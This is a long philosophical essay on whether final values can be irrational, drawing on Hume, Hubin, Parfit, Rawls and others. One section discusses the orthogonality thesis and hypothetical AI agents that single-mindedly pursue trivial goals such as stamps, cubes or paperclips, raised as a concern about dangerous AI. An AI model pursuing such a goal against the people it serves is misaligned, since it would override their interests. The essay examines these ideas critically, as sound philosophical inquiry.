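# Can a person's final values be irrational, inconsistent or mistaken?

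## What is being asked when someone calls a final value irrational?

A person's final values are the things she wants for their own sake. Her instrumental values are the things she wants because she believes they will lead to something else she wants. She may want money in order to buy a house, and the house in order to live somewhere quiet, but sooner or later such a chain reaches something she wants for no further purpose, which is a final value. Philosophers also call final values "final ends" or "basic desires", and writers on internet forums call them "terminal values" or "terminal goals".

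Nobody doubts that instrumental values are open to criticism. Someone who wants a house because she thinks it will be quiet has made a mistake if it stands under a flight path, and evidence can show this. Philosophers of practical reason, who study how people decide by reflection what to do, have long disputed whether final values can be mistaken in a comparable way. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that final values, taken by themselves, cannot be contrary to reason. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has made a similar claim more bluntly, saying that terminal goals cannot be stupid. Opponents think that some things are not worth wanting, and that a person who wants them anyway has gone wrong. But people mean quite different things when they call a final value irrational, and some of what they mean is compatible with Hume's view.

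### Final and instrumental values

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. A shopper pockets their car keys to drive to a supermarket that has chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The shopper no longer has any use for the drive, the car or the keys, but still wants chocolate, and so calls a pizza service to order a chocolate pizza.

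A simple model of decision makes this exact. Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia and he must decide whether to give her penicillin. The model contains his possible actions *A*, the possible outcomes *O*, a utility function *U* that gives each outcome a number for how much he wants it, and the probability *P(O|A)* that he assigns to each outcome if he takes each action. The expected utility of an action is

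EU(*A*) = Σ *U(O)* × *P(O|A)*, summed over all outcomes,

and he picks the action for which it is highest. Let her survival have utility 1 and her death 0. If he thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the drug. If he then comes to believe that the drug causes pneumonia, the probabilities change, the ranking flips, and he will fight to keep penicillin away from her. *U* has not changed at all. Final values belong to *U*, and instrumental values depend on *P(O|A)*.

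Evidence about what leads to what bears on the probabilities. It is much less clear what could bear on *U*, and the model has no way to represent criticism of it. But the model takes *U* as given because it is a device for choosing actions, so it doesn't follow that nobody could ever have grounds for changing *U*.

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, argues that whether a desire is final, or "basic" in his term, depends on how it now relates to the person's other desires and beliefs. Normally a person wants to turn on a tap only because she wants a drink of water. But imagine someone who has so often turned a tap and then enjoyed a cool drink that she now simply wants to turn taps. Her desire grew out of thirst but no longer depends on it. She would want to turn the tap even if she were told the water was off, so Hubin counts her desire as basic. A final value can therefore be recent,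 trivial and the product of conditioning, and explaining how someone came to want a thing does not show that they want it as a means.

People can value a single thing both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, describes a cyclist who values a bike for winning races and also prizes it for its sleek design. Tenen adds that things valued for the sake of something else are not always causal means to it. A baker values the sugar as part of the cake, and a miner values the canary as a sign that the air is safe. People also misjudge which of their values are final. Someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime matters to him only because of human lives and happiness. Yudkowsky calls the attempt to trace such links "cognitive archaeology" and expects errors in it. A person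 can therefore be sincere but wrong in saying that they want something for its own sake, and a critic may discover the mistake.

### Wanting, preferring, intending and judging

"Value" also covers several states of mind, and a criticism that applies to one may not apply to the others. A desire has a single object, while a preference compares one object with another. Hubin suggests that, roughly, a person prefers *x* to *y* when her desire for *x* is stronger than her desire for *y*. A preference can be open to criticism even when neither desire is. Few people would object to a man who wants a tidy garden and wants his children to be well, but many would object if he preferred the tidy garden to his children's well-being.

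An intention, unlike a desire, is a commitment to act. People want plenty of things that they never intend to pursue. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, compare intentions to an architect's blueprints and beliefs to sketches of a building that already stands. If a sketch doesn't match the building, the sketch is wrong. But someone who intends to shop on Wednesday has no reason to drop the intention just because she notices that she has not yet shopped.

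A judgement of value is an opinion that something is good, or that one has a normative reason to want or do it, meaning a consideration that counts in its favour. A person's intentions can conflict with such judgements. In Wallace and Kiesewetter's example, someone reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that he ought to go back to his conference paper. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will, and most treat it as a clear case of irrationality if it is possible at all. The irrationality lies in the mismatch between judgement and intention, so one can identify it without deciding whether reading the novel is worthwhile.

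Philosophers disagree about whether valuing is a kind of belief or a kind of desire. Tenen cites David Lewis, who holds that valuing a thing is desiring to desire it, and Michael Smith, who holds that it is believing that one has a normative reason. If valuing is a kind of belief, a final value might be false, but if it is a kind of desire, critics need some other way to find fault with it. Hubin grants that people have fleeting desires that don't reflect any of their real values, and that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better term for what he has in mind. He keeps "desire" because it has always been the term in this dispute, and he thinks the choice of term doesn't affect his arguments.

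### The man who counts blades of grass

Rawls (1999; first published 1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives the example that later writers have used most. He imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and has unusual skills, since he makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

Rawls holds that what is good for a person depends on the plan of life it would be rational for that person to follow. His Aristotelian Principle is a separate, psychological claim that people tend to prefer activities that draw on more of their abilities. The principle is false of the grass counter, and Rawls uses him to show that the definition of a person's good still works without it. He concludes that counting grass really is good for this man.

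He accepts that verdict only if it is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and no other activity, and if nobody can feasibly change him. Anyone who met the man would be surprised and would try other explanations first. Perhaps he is neurotic, acquired an aversion to human company early in life, and counts grass to avoid people. Counting would then be a means, his final value would be something like being left alone, and one could ask whether there were better ways to get it.

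Rawls's man takes pleasure in counting, so one might say that pleasure is what he wants for its own sake, which is a very common final value. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, retells the case with counting as the man's only *desire*. This version is harder because a man who wants the counting itself, and would still want it on days when it gave him no pleasure, cannot defend himself by pointing to something that everyone else wants too.

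### What one might hold against him

Suppose an acquaintance says that his counting is irrational. She could have at least six complaints in mind.

The grass counter might falsely believe that a university needs his totals. His counting would then be instrumental, and she could get him to stop by showing him that no such university exists. Being wrong would not by itself make him irrational. Parfit (2001) gives the case of a man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump and only thinks he does. If the grass counter believed in the university against all the evidence, it would be his belief that was irrational. But if he wants to count for its own sake, there is no such belief for her to correct.

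The grass counter's wants might instead conflict with each other. Philosophers now call failures of fit between a person's attitudes structural irrationality. *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a shopper who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike now. An observer can tell that she is incoherent without knowing whether she needs groceries or which of the three attitudes she should give up. Such incoherence is as clear a case of irrationality as any. But the grass counter, as described, is not incoherent. He earns his fees, goes to the lawn and counts. If he sometimes also wants to stay indoors with his mathematics, he merely lacks the time to do both.

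The acquaintance may instead think that the want is not worth having, which is probably the most common complaint about the grass counter. This is a complaint about substantive rationality, which concerns whether each attitude is a proper response to the reasons for and against it. When people say that it isn't rational to gamble one's life savings on a horse race, they mean that the reasons against doing so are strong, and they need not think the gambler is incoherent. Similarly, the acquaintance may think that the grass counter has no reason to care about his totals, or far better reasons to care about other things.

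Whether this amounts to a charge of *irrationality* is disputed. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that some philosophers, including John Broome, confine the word to structural failures. In one of their arguments, a woman called Lois has a piece of fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it. These philosophers conclude that failing to respond to one's reasons is not the same as being irrational. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it requires people to respond only to reasons that their evidence makes available, and Lois's evidence does not reveal the salmonella. This answer works for Lois, and it also strengthens the complaint about the grass counter. If there is a reason against spending one's life on lawns, he has all the information he needs to see it, and he remains unmoved.

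Someone who calls a grass counter's final value irrational might only mean that she cannot understand him, which by itself is not a charge of irrationality. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, observes that it is hard to see what the grass counter sees in his activity, and describes its object as baffling and seemingly unworthy of pursuit. An object can be baffling without being unworthy of pursuit, because bafflement is partly a fact about the person who is baffled. It might lift if the man explained himself, or if she met more people like him. The other stock example, a person who wants a saucer of mud and can give no further account of it, raises the same difficulty.

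A critic might say that the grass counter harms himself. Heathwood separates two ways in which getting what one wants can be bad for a person. Something is bad in itself for someone if, of two lives exactly alike except for it, the life that contains it is worse for him. Something is bad all things considered if he would have been better off without it, given everything it leads to. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river benefits from quenching his thirst but is worse off overall because he falls ill. The same may be true of a grass counter who gets sunstroke. His desire can then be criticized on the basis of his other desires, just as Hubin allows that a wish to watch the late show every night can be irrational if it keeps a person from things that matter more to him. If the grass counter truly does not mind the sunstroke, this criticism no longer applies, and a critic who still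 objects is again saying that he cares about the wrong things.

The last complaint would be that he is immoral. He is a useful example partly because he is harmless, so indignation doesn't get in the way of asking whether he is rational. Immorality and irrationality are separate charges. Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from Stephen Darwall the case of Jo, who intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational. She could become coherent by intending to use the cleaver, but this would not make her any more moral.

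### "Stupid", and a sharper question

People use "stupid" for all of these complaints, and apply it to the man, his methods and his aim without distinguishing them. The man isn't stupid, since he earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems, and neither are his methods, since selling the solutions supports him while he counts grass. Suppose two people argue about his aim. One calls it stupid, meaning that totals of grass blades are not worth having. The other replies that a final value cannot be stupid, meaning that nobody can show that the man reasoned badly. These claims don't contradict each other. The claim that no final value is stupid is trivially true if "stupid" means badly chosen as a means, because nobody chooses a final value as a means. If "stupid" means not worth wanting, the claim is a large philosophical thesis that needs an argument. Yudkowsky notes a related confusion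 in politics, where people who share values and disagree only about the facts decide that their opponents must be sociopaths.

Hubin concedes at the start of his paper that "desires can be crazy", then looks for a question that doesn't depend on which insult we use. He sets aside criticism of a desire for its effects and calls what remains noninstrumental irrationality. Intrinsic irrationality is a narrower class of this, which would depend only on the desire itself, not on anything else the person believes or wants.

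Hubin then asks why it matters whether a basic desire can be irrational. Many philosophers think that what it is rational for a person to do depends on what that person wants, and their critics ask how satisfying a desire could make an action rational if the desire itself is irrational. Hubin calls a desire "rationally impotent" if it lacks the power that desires ordinarily have to count in favour of acting on them. He therefore asks, "Can a logically satisfiable basic desire be rationally impotent?"

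The words "logically satisfiable" exclude cases like that of a mathematician who wants to prove a conjecture that, unknown to anyone, has no proof. She has a reason to try if we go by her own beliefs. But if we correct her beliefs and keep her aims, as a well-informed adviser would, her desire gives her no reason to act, because no action could satisfy it. This doesn't show whether her aim was worth having, and people who worry about the grass counter aren't worried that counting grass is logically impossible.

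Suppose the man who wants to count blades of grass has a free afternoon, the lawn is open, and counting wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants. Does he have any reason at all to go? Hubin would say that he does. One can agree and still find the desire silly, pity the man, or hope that he grows out of it. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why thirst can give someone a reason to act but this desire can't.

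Hubin leaves open whether a basic desire could be irrational in a way that weakens the reason it gives without cancelling it. He also assumes that desires normally give reasons, which some of his opponents deny. They think that a thirsty person's reason to drink comes from what is good about drinking and would exist whether or not she wanted to drink. On their view, the grass counter's desire gives him no reason to go to the lawn, but this doesn't set it apart, because no desire gives anyone a reason for anything. They would ask instead whether there is anything good about knowing how many blades of grass are in a park square.

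## Why would final values be beyond rational criticism?

Hume thought reasoning could not settle what is worth wanting for its own sake. A man can work out the quickest way to count the blades of grass in a park square, but on Hume's view no reasoning could show him that the total isn't worth having. Later writers have reached the same conclusion for other reasons. Some say there is nothing to judge a final value against, and others say every justification has to stop somewhere. Hubin says nobody has yet produced a workable theory of how a basic desire could be irrational. Someone can reject one of these arguments and still accept another.

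### Hume: desires represent nothing

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that he could prefer "the destruction of the world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. Nor would it be contrary to reason, he thought, to choose his own ruin in order to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer what he himself recognised as the lesser good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) traces these claims to Hume's narrow conception of reason. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

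1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood, so only what can be true or false can be contrary to reason.
2. Only what represents the world can be true or false.
3. Passions, which for Hume include desires, represent nothing. They are "original existences".
4. So no desire can be contrary to reason.

If the street is dry, a belief that it is raining is false, but a wish for rain is only unfulfilled. Hume still lets us call a desire unreasonable in a loose sense when it rests on a false belief. Hubin's examples are a man who wants a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, and one who avoids a cliff edge because he expects it to turn into whipped cream. In both cases the fault is in the belief, and someone who wants a thing purely for its own sake has no such belief to correct.

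On this argument, far too few people count as irrational. John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is his only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames kill him. Unlike the man in Parfit's hotel, who jumps because he wrongly thinks it is burning, Broome's man believes nothing false. Hume would have to say either that nobody could behave like this or that there is nothing irrational about it. Most self-described Humeans want to say neither. They think that rationality consists in taking suitable means to one's ends, and the singing man clearly fails to do this.

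Hume might answer that the man chooses means insufficient for his end, a fault Hume does mention. Hubin considers this answer in the case of a gambler who knows that the events he bets on are independent, cares only about winning, and still bets as if earlier results affected later ones. The gambler has made no mistake in his beliefs, and neither his bet nor his desire to place it represents anything. So Hume could call him irrational only by giving up the premise that everything contrary to reason must represent something. Without that premise, Hume has no argument that final values are beyond rational criticism.

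Several interpreters, including Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard, conclude that Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason, though Kieran Setiya disputes this. If the sceptical reading is right, Hume's view implies that neither the grass counter nor the singing man is irrational, and for the same reason. It therefore doesn't support people who want to criticise means but not ends.

The premise that links reason to truth doesn't fit even beliefs very well. Like Parfit's hotel guest, a driver with excellent but misleading evidence that a certain highway leads to Memphis is mistaken but not irrational. A belief is irrational when it fails to respond to the evidence. Once a Humean grants this, an opponent can say that a desire is irrational when it fails to respond to the reasons for and against wanting its object. The opponent may be wrong that there are such reasons, but she doesn't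 have to claim that desires represent anything.

Philosophers now often restate Hume's contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) repeats the standard comparison with shopping. A shopper's list governs what goes into the basket, while a detective following the shopper has to make his own list match what is in the basket. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's. This explains why a desire isn't at fault merely because the world fails to match it, but it doesn't show that a desire can't be at fault in some other way. A shopping list that contains only salt can still be criticized, even though it isn't supposed to match what is already in the basket.

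Fehige holds that ends cannot be irrational, but he thinks direction of fit does not help explain why desires give people reasons. On the direction-of-fit view, the world *should* match a desire. If "should" means only that people tend to bring about what they want, then a desire is a mere tendency, and it is hard to see why a tendency to do something gives anyone a reason to do it. If "should" means that it is rational for people to bring about what they want, the explanation is circular.

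### Miles: there is nothing to judge a terminal goal against

Robert Miles offers a simpler argument in a video addressed to viewers who had called an imaginary stamp-collecting machine stupid. He begins with things that plainly can be stupid. Someone who looks out at a snowman and concludes that it is a warm day has a stupid belief, because he is ignoring the evidence. Going out into the snow without a coat is stupid for a person who wants to keep warm, but sensible for a person who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down. Hunting for a pogo stick is a stupid way to reach a distant town, though perhaps a good way to have fun. Miles then argues roughly as follows:

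1. Actions and instrumental goals are stupid only relative to some further goal.
2. A terminal goal serves no further goal.
3. So there is nothing to judge a terminal goal against, and it cannot be stupid.

He also explains that stamp collecting looks stupid because it would be a poor means to what humans want. Human aims would look just as bad to the machine, since they result in so few stamps.

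A terminal goal serves no further goal, but this shows only that we can't judge it by a further goal. To conclude that it is beyond rational criticism, Miles also needs the premise that only goals can be standards for judging goals. His own account of beliefs should make us doubt this premise, because he judges beliefs by evidence, and evidence isn't a goal. Someone who thinks that some things are worth wanting and others aren't will say that we can judge goals by reasons, much as we judge beliefs by evidence.

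Hume's principle, which Miles relies on, might fill the gap. It holds that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. "It is snowing" doesn't imply "you ought to put on a coat" unless we add, for instance, that you ought to stay alive. But this leaves open which basic ought-statements are true. Someone who holds that people ought to avoid agony can treat this as a starting point without deriving it from any facts. The principle also causes trouble for the kind of ought Miles favours. "The machine wants stamps" is a statement about what is, so it doesn't imply that the machine ought to look for stamps unless we add that agents ought to take the means to their goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers can raise some of the same doubts about this ought as about the moral ought.

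Even if goals were the only standards, most people have several and can judge one by another. Hubin cites John Stuart Mill's "Paradox of Happiness", which seems to imply that a person who wants her own happiness above all would do well to cultivate other desires. Similarly, Fehige says that anyone who cares about getting what he wants has good grounds to try to overcome a taste for cigarettes or a passion for someone who doesn't respond to his advances. He may want the object of such a passion for its own sake and still sensibly wish to be rid of the passion. The stamp collector is immune to this sort of criticism only because Miles gives it a single goal. Hubin adds that a desire a person sensibly wishes to be rid of still gives him some reason to act on it while he has it.

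Hubin also makes a more careful version of Miles's point. He accepts that there are standards other than a person's own goals, and that things can be desirable in themselves from a moral, an aesthetic or even a military point of view. But counting grass has no military value, and nobody calls the grass counter irrational for that. For any set of desires, someone could devise a standard that it fails and, if the set is consistent, another that it passes. So a critic who shows that a final value fails her standard must also show that rationality requires everyone to accept that standard. If she says that her standard, unlike the military one, isn't arbitrary, Hubin will ask what standard of arbitrariness she is using.

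This is a hard question for the critic, but Hubin faces it too. He thinks that people rationally ought to take good means to their ends, so he needs to explain why everyone is bound by that requirement.

### Dreier and the tortoise

James Dreier (2001) draws an answer from a puzzle about logic that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In Carroll's dialogue, a Tortoise accepts that (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he declines to accept that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to agree that (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true, but the Tortoise still declines to accept Z. Achilles could go on adding premises for ever without getting him to accept it. The Tortoise has all the premises he needs, but he won't apply *modus ponens*, the rule of inference that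 lets one conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

Suppose a woman intends to run a marathon and believes that she will do so only if she trains, but neither intends to train nor gives up on the marathon, because she never applies means-end reasoning to her ends. If a friend persuaded her to adopt the further end of doing whatever means-end rationality requires, nothing would change, because she would have to take the means to that end too, which she never does. So a disposition to reason from ends to means cannot just be one more end that a person happens to have.

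Dreier infers from this that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". Ordinarily we give someone a reason by getting her to accept considerations from which she draws a conclusion. This could never work with a person who draws no practical conclusions from her ends, so accepting means-end rationality is a condition of being open to practical reasons at all. If Dreier is right, goals have the special standing that Miles's argument needs and that moral or aesthetic standards lack.

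The inference doesn't seem to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if nobody can have practical reasons without being disposed to reason from ends to means, nothing follows about what those reasons are. In the case of belief, it is doubtful that a person has reason to believe something only if she is disposed to reach it by *modus ponens*. The Tortoise has good grounds for A, B and C, and these arguably give him a reason to believe Z even though he will never draw the conclusion. The available evidence may be enough by itself to give someone a reason. Similarly, the marathon runner may need means-end reasoning to act on a reason to protect her health, but that doesn't settle whether she has the reason because she wants to be healthy or because health is worth having.

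### The regress: justification has to stop somewhere

A woman takes a pill. Asked why, she says that she wants her headache to stop. Asked why she wants *that*, she may have an answer to do with the work she has to finish, but she would probably want the pain to stop anyway, and at some point the questioner will get no further. Many people take this to show that final values are beyond criticism. Their argument is something like this:

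1. To justify wanting one thing, a person must cite something else that she wants.
2. She cannot go on citing further things for ever, and she has to stop at her final values.
3. So she cannot justify her final values.
4. Nobody can fairly criticise her for failing to justify what it is impossible to justify.

Hubin accepts much of this. He says that we can look into the causes, content and consequences of a basic desire, but that there are no reasons for it. Nearly all human beings want to avoid pain, and their shared physiology and psychology explain why, whereas hardly anyone wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. But explaining why a desire is common doesn't justify it, and Hubin thinks the two desires are equally basic and equally lack any further rational foundation. He therefore suggests that before we ask somebody with strange basic desires to give reasons for them, we should make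 sure we can give reasons for ours.

A similar regress arises for beliefs. Someone believes that the train leaves at nine because the timetable says so, and that the timetable says so because she can see it. She soon reaches beliefs that she doesn't base on any others, and the Tortoise reminds us that she also has to make inferences that no further premise could force on her. Few people conclude from this that one stopping point is as good as another. A man who believes without grounds that he is made of glass can't excuse himself by observing that all justification comes to an end.

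Humeans reply that a belief resting on no other belief can still be false, because the world may not be as the believer thinks. They say nothing comparable could make a final value mistaken. This may be true, but it relies on Hume's claim that desires represent nothing, which has its own difficulties. The regress argument then adds very little, since it shows only that a person cannot justify her final values by pointing to further ends, and that is already part of what "final" means.

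Critics will also dispute the assumption that only a further end could justify wanting something. The woman with the headache can describe what it feels like without mentioning any further purpose, yet many philosophers think she has given an excellent reason for wanting it to stop. Hubin would ask them to explain the sense of "reason" in which she has one and the grass counter doesn't. That is a fair request, but the regress alone gives us no grounds to think they can't meet it.

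People sometimes compare final values with the axioms of a mathematical theory, which mathematicians use in proofs without proving them. The comparison is apt, but it gives little reason to think final values are beyond criticism. Mathematicians give up a set of axioms if it turns out to be inconsistent, and a person's final values might also turn out to be inconsistent with one another.

### Hubin: critics owe us a theory

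Hubin rejects Hume's argument but defends Hume's position on other grounds. He finds it plausible from the start that a basic desire counts in favour of acting on it, whatever the desire is for. He thinks that anyone who denies this of some basic desires should explain why those desires are different. He distinguishes this "burden of introduction" from a burden of proof, because critics only have to put forward a theory, which philosophers can then assess without favouring either side. Hubin examines the proposals of three philosophers, finds that they fail, and concludes that it is reasonable to keep the initial view.

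Richard Brandt holds that a desire is irrational if the person would lose it once vividly aware of the relevant facts. Richard Norman holds that an unintelligible desire gives no reason for acting. Derek Parfit objects to arbitrary patterns of concern, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays.

Fehige issues a similar challenge. He asks for a case in which reason recommends a change of desire that would not promise more fulfilment of desires overall. He considers some candidates, including a person who has never properly imagined what she wants and a person whose enthusiasm comes from a drug, and rejects them all. But he can reject them only because of how he defines desire. On his definition, someone desires a thing if she *would* be pleased on representing it to herself fully and vividly, and he proposes refinements, such as that she be sober and calm. An enthusiasm that comes from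 a drug is then not a desire at all, though other people would say that the person has a final value that fails a test. Fehige builds a good deal into the notion of an end, and he acknowledges at the outset that the merit of his view depends on how much one builds in.

Hubin concedes that the failure of three theories doesn't show that every theory must fail. His starting point raises a more serious worry. If a man would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched, many people's first reaction is that his preference is about as irrational as a preference can be. They could say that the burden of explanation is on the Humean. Hubin could answer that they are reacting to the man's wickedness, or to their own bafflement, and mistaking that reaction for a perception of irrationality. This answer is quite good for this case, but it is less convincing for a man who knowingly chooses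 his own ruin to save a stranger from a moment's unease, because he isn't wicked and his motive is easy enough to understand.

Critics of final values may not be the only ones who need a theory. Parfit writes that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and Hubin dismisses this as a bald assertion. But the claim that every basic desire gives its holder a reason also needs defending, and Fehige shows that its plausibility depends on what a desire is. Suppose that "desire" means whatever causes a person to act, and that a man performs an action because the thought crosses his mind that it would maximise the number of garden chairs in the world. It is unclear why that would make the action reasonable. Fehige instead takes a desire to be a pleasure or pain that a person feels at the thought of something, so that what he desires truly matters to him. This is a more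 attractive account of why desires give reasons, but it is a substantial theory that a critic might reject, and Hubin's argument doesn't supply it.

Hubin concedes that if there were a correct standard of what is desirable in itself, a basic desire that failed it would be better called "mistaken" than "irrational". A person can hold a false belief without being irrational, as the driver bound for Memphis does, and perhaps a person can want the wrong thing in a similar way. He suspects that the difference may be partly verbal, since people who believe in such a standard will naturally say that a mistaken desire gives no reason to act. But the distinction means that a Humean who shows that no final value is irrational has not yet shown that none is mistaken.

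### Could a clever agent want anything at all?

Miles combines his argument with the orthogonality thesis, a claim about artificial intelligence that is easily confused with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis after the mathematical term for axes at right angles. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. An artificial mind might excel at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

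The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. Bostrom mentions that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he restricts it to goals that are not unmanageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies the restricted thesis must believe, among other things, that there is some goal that even a wealthy human society, highly motivated to achieve it, could not pursue effectively. Armstrong thinks this runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

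The orthogonality thesis, which says that a clever agent could have any final goal, can be true even if some final goals are irrational. Bostrom writes of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding, and he takes no stand on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational. Such a man could plan superbly and still lack some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational person would have. Bostrom says the same about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a very clever planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

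The orthogonality thesis could also be false even if no final goal is irrational. Suppose that any mind able to plan well has to learn by exploring, and in the process comes to value novelty for its own sake. A brilliant agent indifferent to novelty could not then exist, so the thesis would be false, but being indifferent to novelty would still not be irrational. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and we cannot infer from it whether any of them wants the wrong things.

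In debates about AI, people mainly use the thesis to answer those who, like Miles's viewers, think a machine with a trivial goal would be too stupid to be dangerous. *Orthogonality*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same case using the example of tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell large numbers of these cubes to feed her family would not stop making them because she found them boring. The mental machinery she uses to work out how to make cubes could directly steer the actions of another mind, which would keep making them for no further purpose. That mind might do very well in an ethics exam and still make cubes. If we called its goal arbitrary, it could say the same of ours.

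This is a good answer to anyone who expects a clever machine to lose interest in cubes. It doesn't show that the machine would be making no mistake, since being impossible to persuade doesn't make the Tortoise right about the triangle. The supplement does claim that some imaginary aliens, who care intensely about having a prime number of stones in their nests, are neither confused nor factually wrong. One can reject that claim and still accept everything about the cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares are also less severe about people than Miles is about terminal goals. In a footnote, they allow that it can make sense to tell a person that she values the wrong things, because she may share enough of our ways of assessing preferences for an argument to change her mind.

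Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation of intelligence from values. Evolution, he argues, has equipped animals with "vicarious selectors", which rule out bad actions before those actions can kill. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These selectors are values, and they also spare the animal from considering countless useless options. An agent that judged everything by one overriding goal would have no such help. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other possibilities, which is more than any physical computer could do. Heylighen thinks that large language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values together with human knowledge, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human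 flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen is probably right that a capable planner must be able to ignore most of what it could consider, but it may be able to do this without values that compete with its main goal. The woman who sells titanium cubes has all the usual human selectors and can use them to make cubes efficiently. An engineer can learn from experience that sunspots rarely matter to factories, whatever the factories produce. Heylighen would reply that the woman's other values also limit what she will do for the sake of cubes. That is true of her, but it doesn't show that every planner must have such limits. His claim about language models is empirical, and an imagined request for a paperclip factory is weak evidence for it.

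If he were right about all this, a superintelligence that cared only about counting sand could not exist, but that would not settle whether wanting to count sand is a mistake. Rawls's grass counter is a product of evolution like everyone else and presumably spits out bitter berries, yet we can still ask whether counting grass is worthwhile.

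## Are some final values irrational in themselves?

Hubin asks critics for a theory of how a final value could be irrational when it doesn't depend on a false belief. The best-known attempt starts from an example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an imaginary man who would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. Most people who hear of him immediately think that something has gone wrong, but they disagree about what it is, and some philosophers think he has made no mistake.

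### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, and treats this as a matter of degree. A wholly irrational desire gives no direct reason to act, though it may give an indirect one. For example, someone with claustrophobia may know that he is safe in a small room and still want to get out. His desire is irrational, but it makes him intensely dislike being there, and that is a reason to leave.

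Parfit is reluctant to call a desire irrational just because it is odd. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He thinks likes and dislikes of this sort cannot be irrational. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants, for no reason, that there should be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He even defends couples who are said to have jumped off cliffs at the height of their ecstasy, since they may have wanted their lives to end at the best point. Presumably he wouldn't call Rawls's grass counter irrational either, since the man enjoys counting.

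Nobody is irrational for finding one experience more painful than another. But if someone has to undergo one of two pains and prefers the one that will hurt more, his preference needs an explanation. He may want to do penance, toughen himself or strengthen his will, or he may think that suffering brings wisdom. Parfit therefore describes a man whose preference has no such explanation.

The man is a hedonist who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds what is happening to him in the normal way. But beforehand he would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, and that he himself will be the one who suffers. He also knows that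 Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. His indifference is a bare fact about him. Parfit's argument against him is short:

1. The fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
2. The man has no other reason to prefer it.
3. Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational.
4. So the man's preference is irrational.

Parfit describes two other people similar to this man. One cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other is an altruist who cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home. He gives generously if a fire or flood strikes them, but gives nothing to victims a mile and a quarter away. He really does care much less about people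 beyond the mile, and isn't just using it as a policy to limit his giving. Parfit thinks that a man who cared about nobody else would be deplorable but perhaps not irrational, and he doesn't consider people irrational for favouring their own community. He objects to the altruist for caring greatly about a stranger's suffering at just under a mile and hardly at all at just over.

Parfit says that in each case a person cares less about something because of its position in time or space, and draws an arbitrary line. The line itself is probably not the problem. Suppose the altruist's concern faded smoothly, from full strength at nine-tenths of a mile to almost nothing at eleven-tenths. He would draw no sharp line, but he would seem no more sensible. His attitude presumably bothers people because distance has nothing to do with how much a stranger's suffering matters. If that objection is sound,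 it also applies to the many people whose concern fades slowly with distance.

### Arbitrary from whose standpoint?

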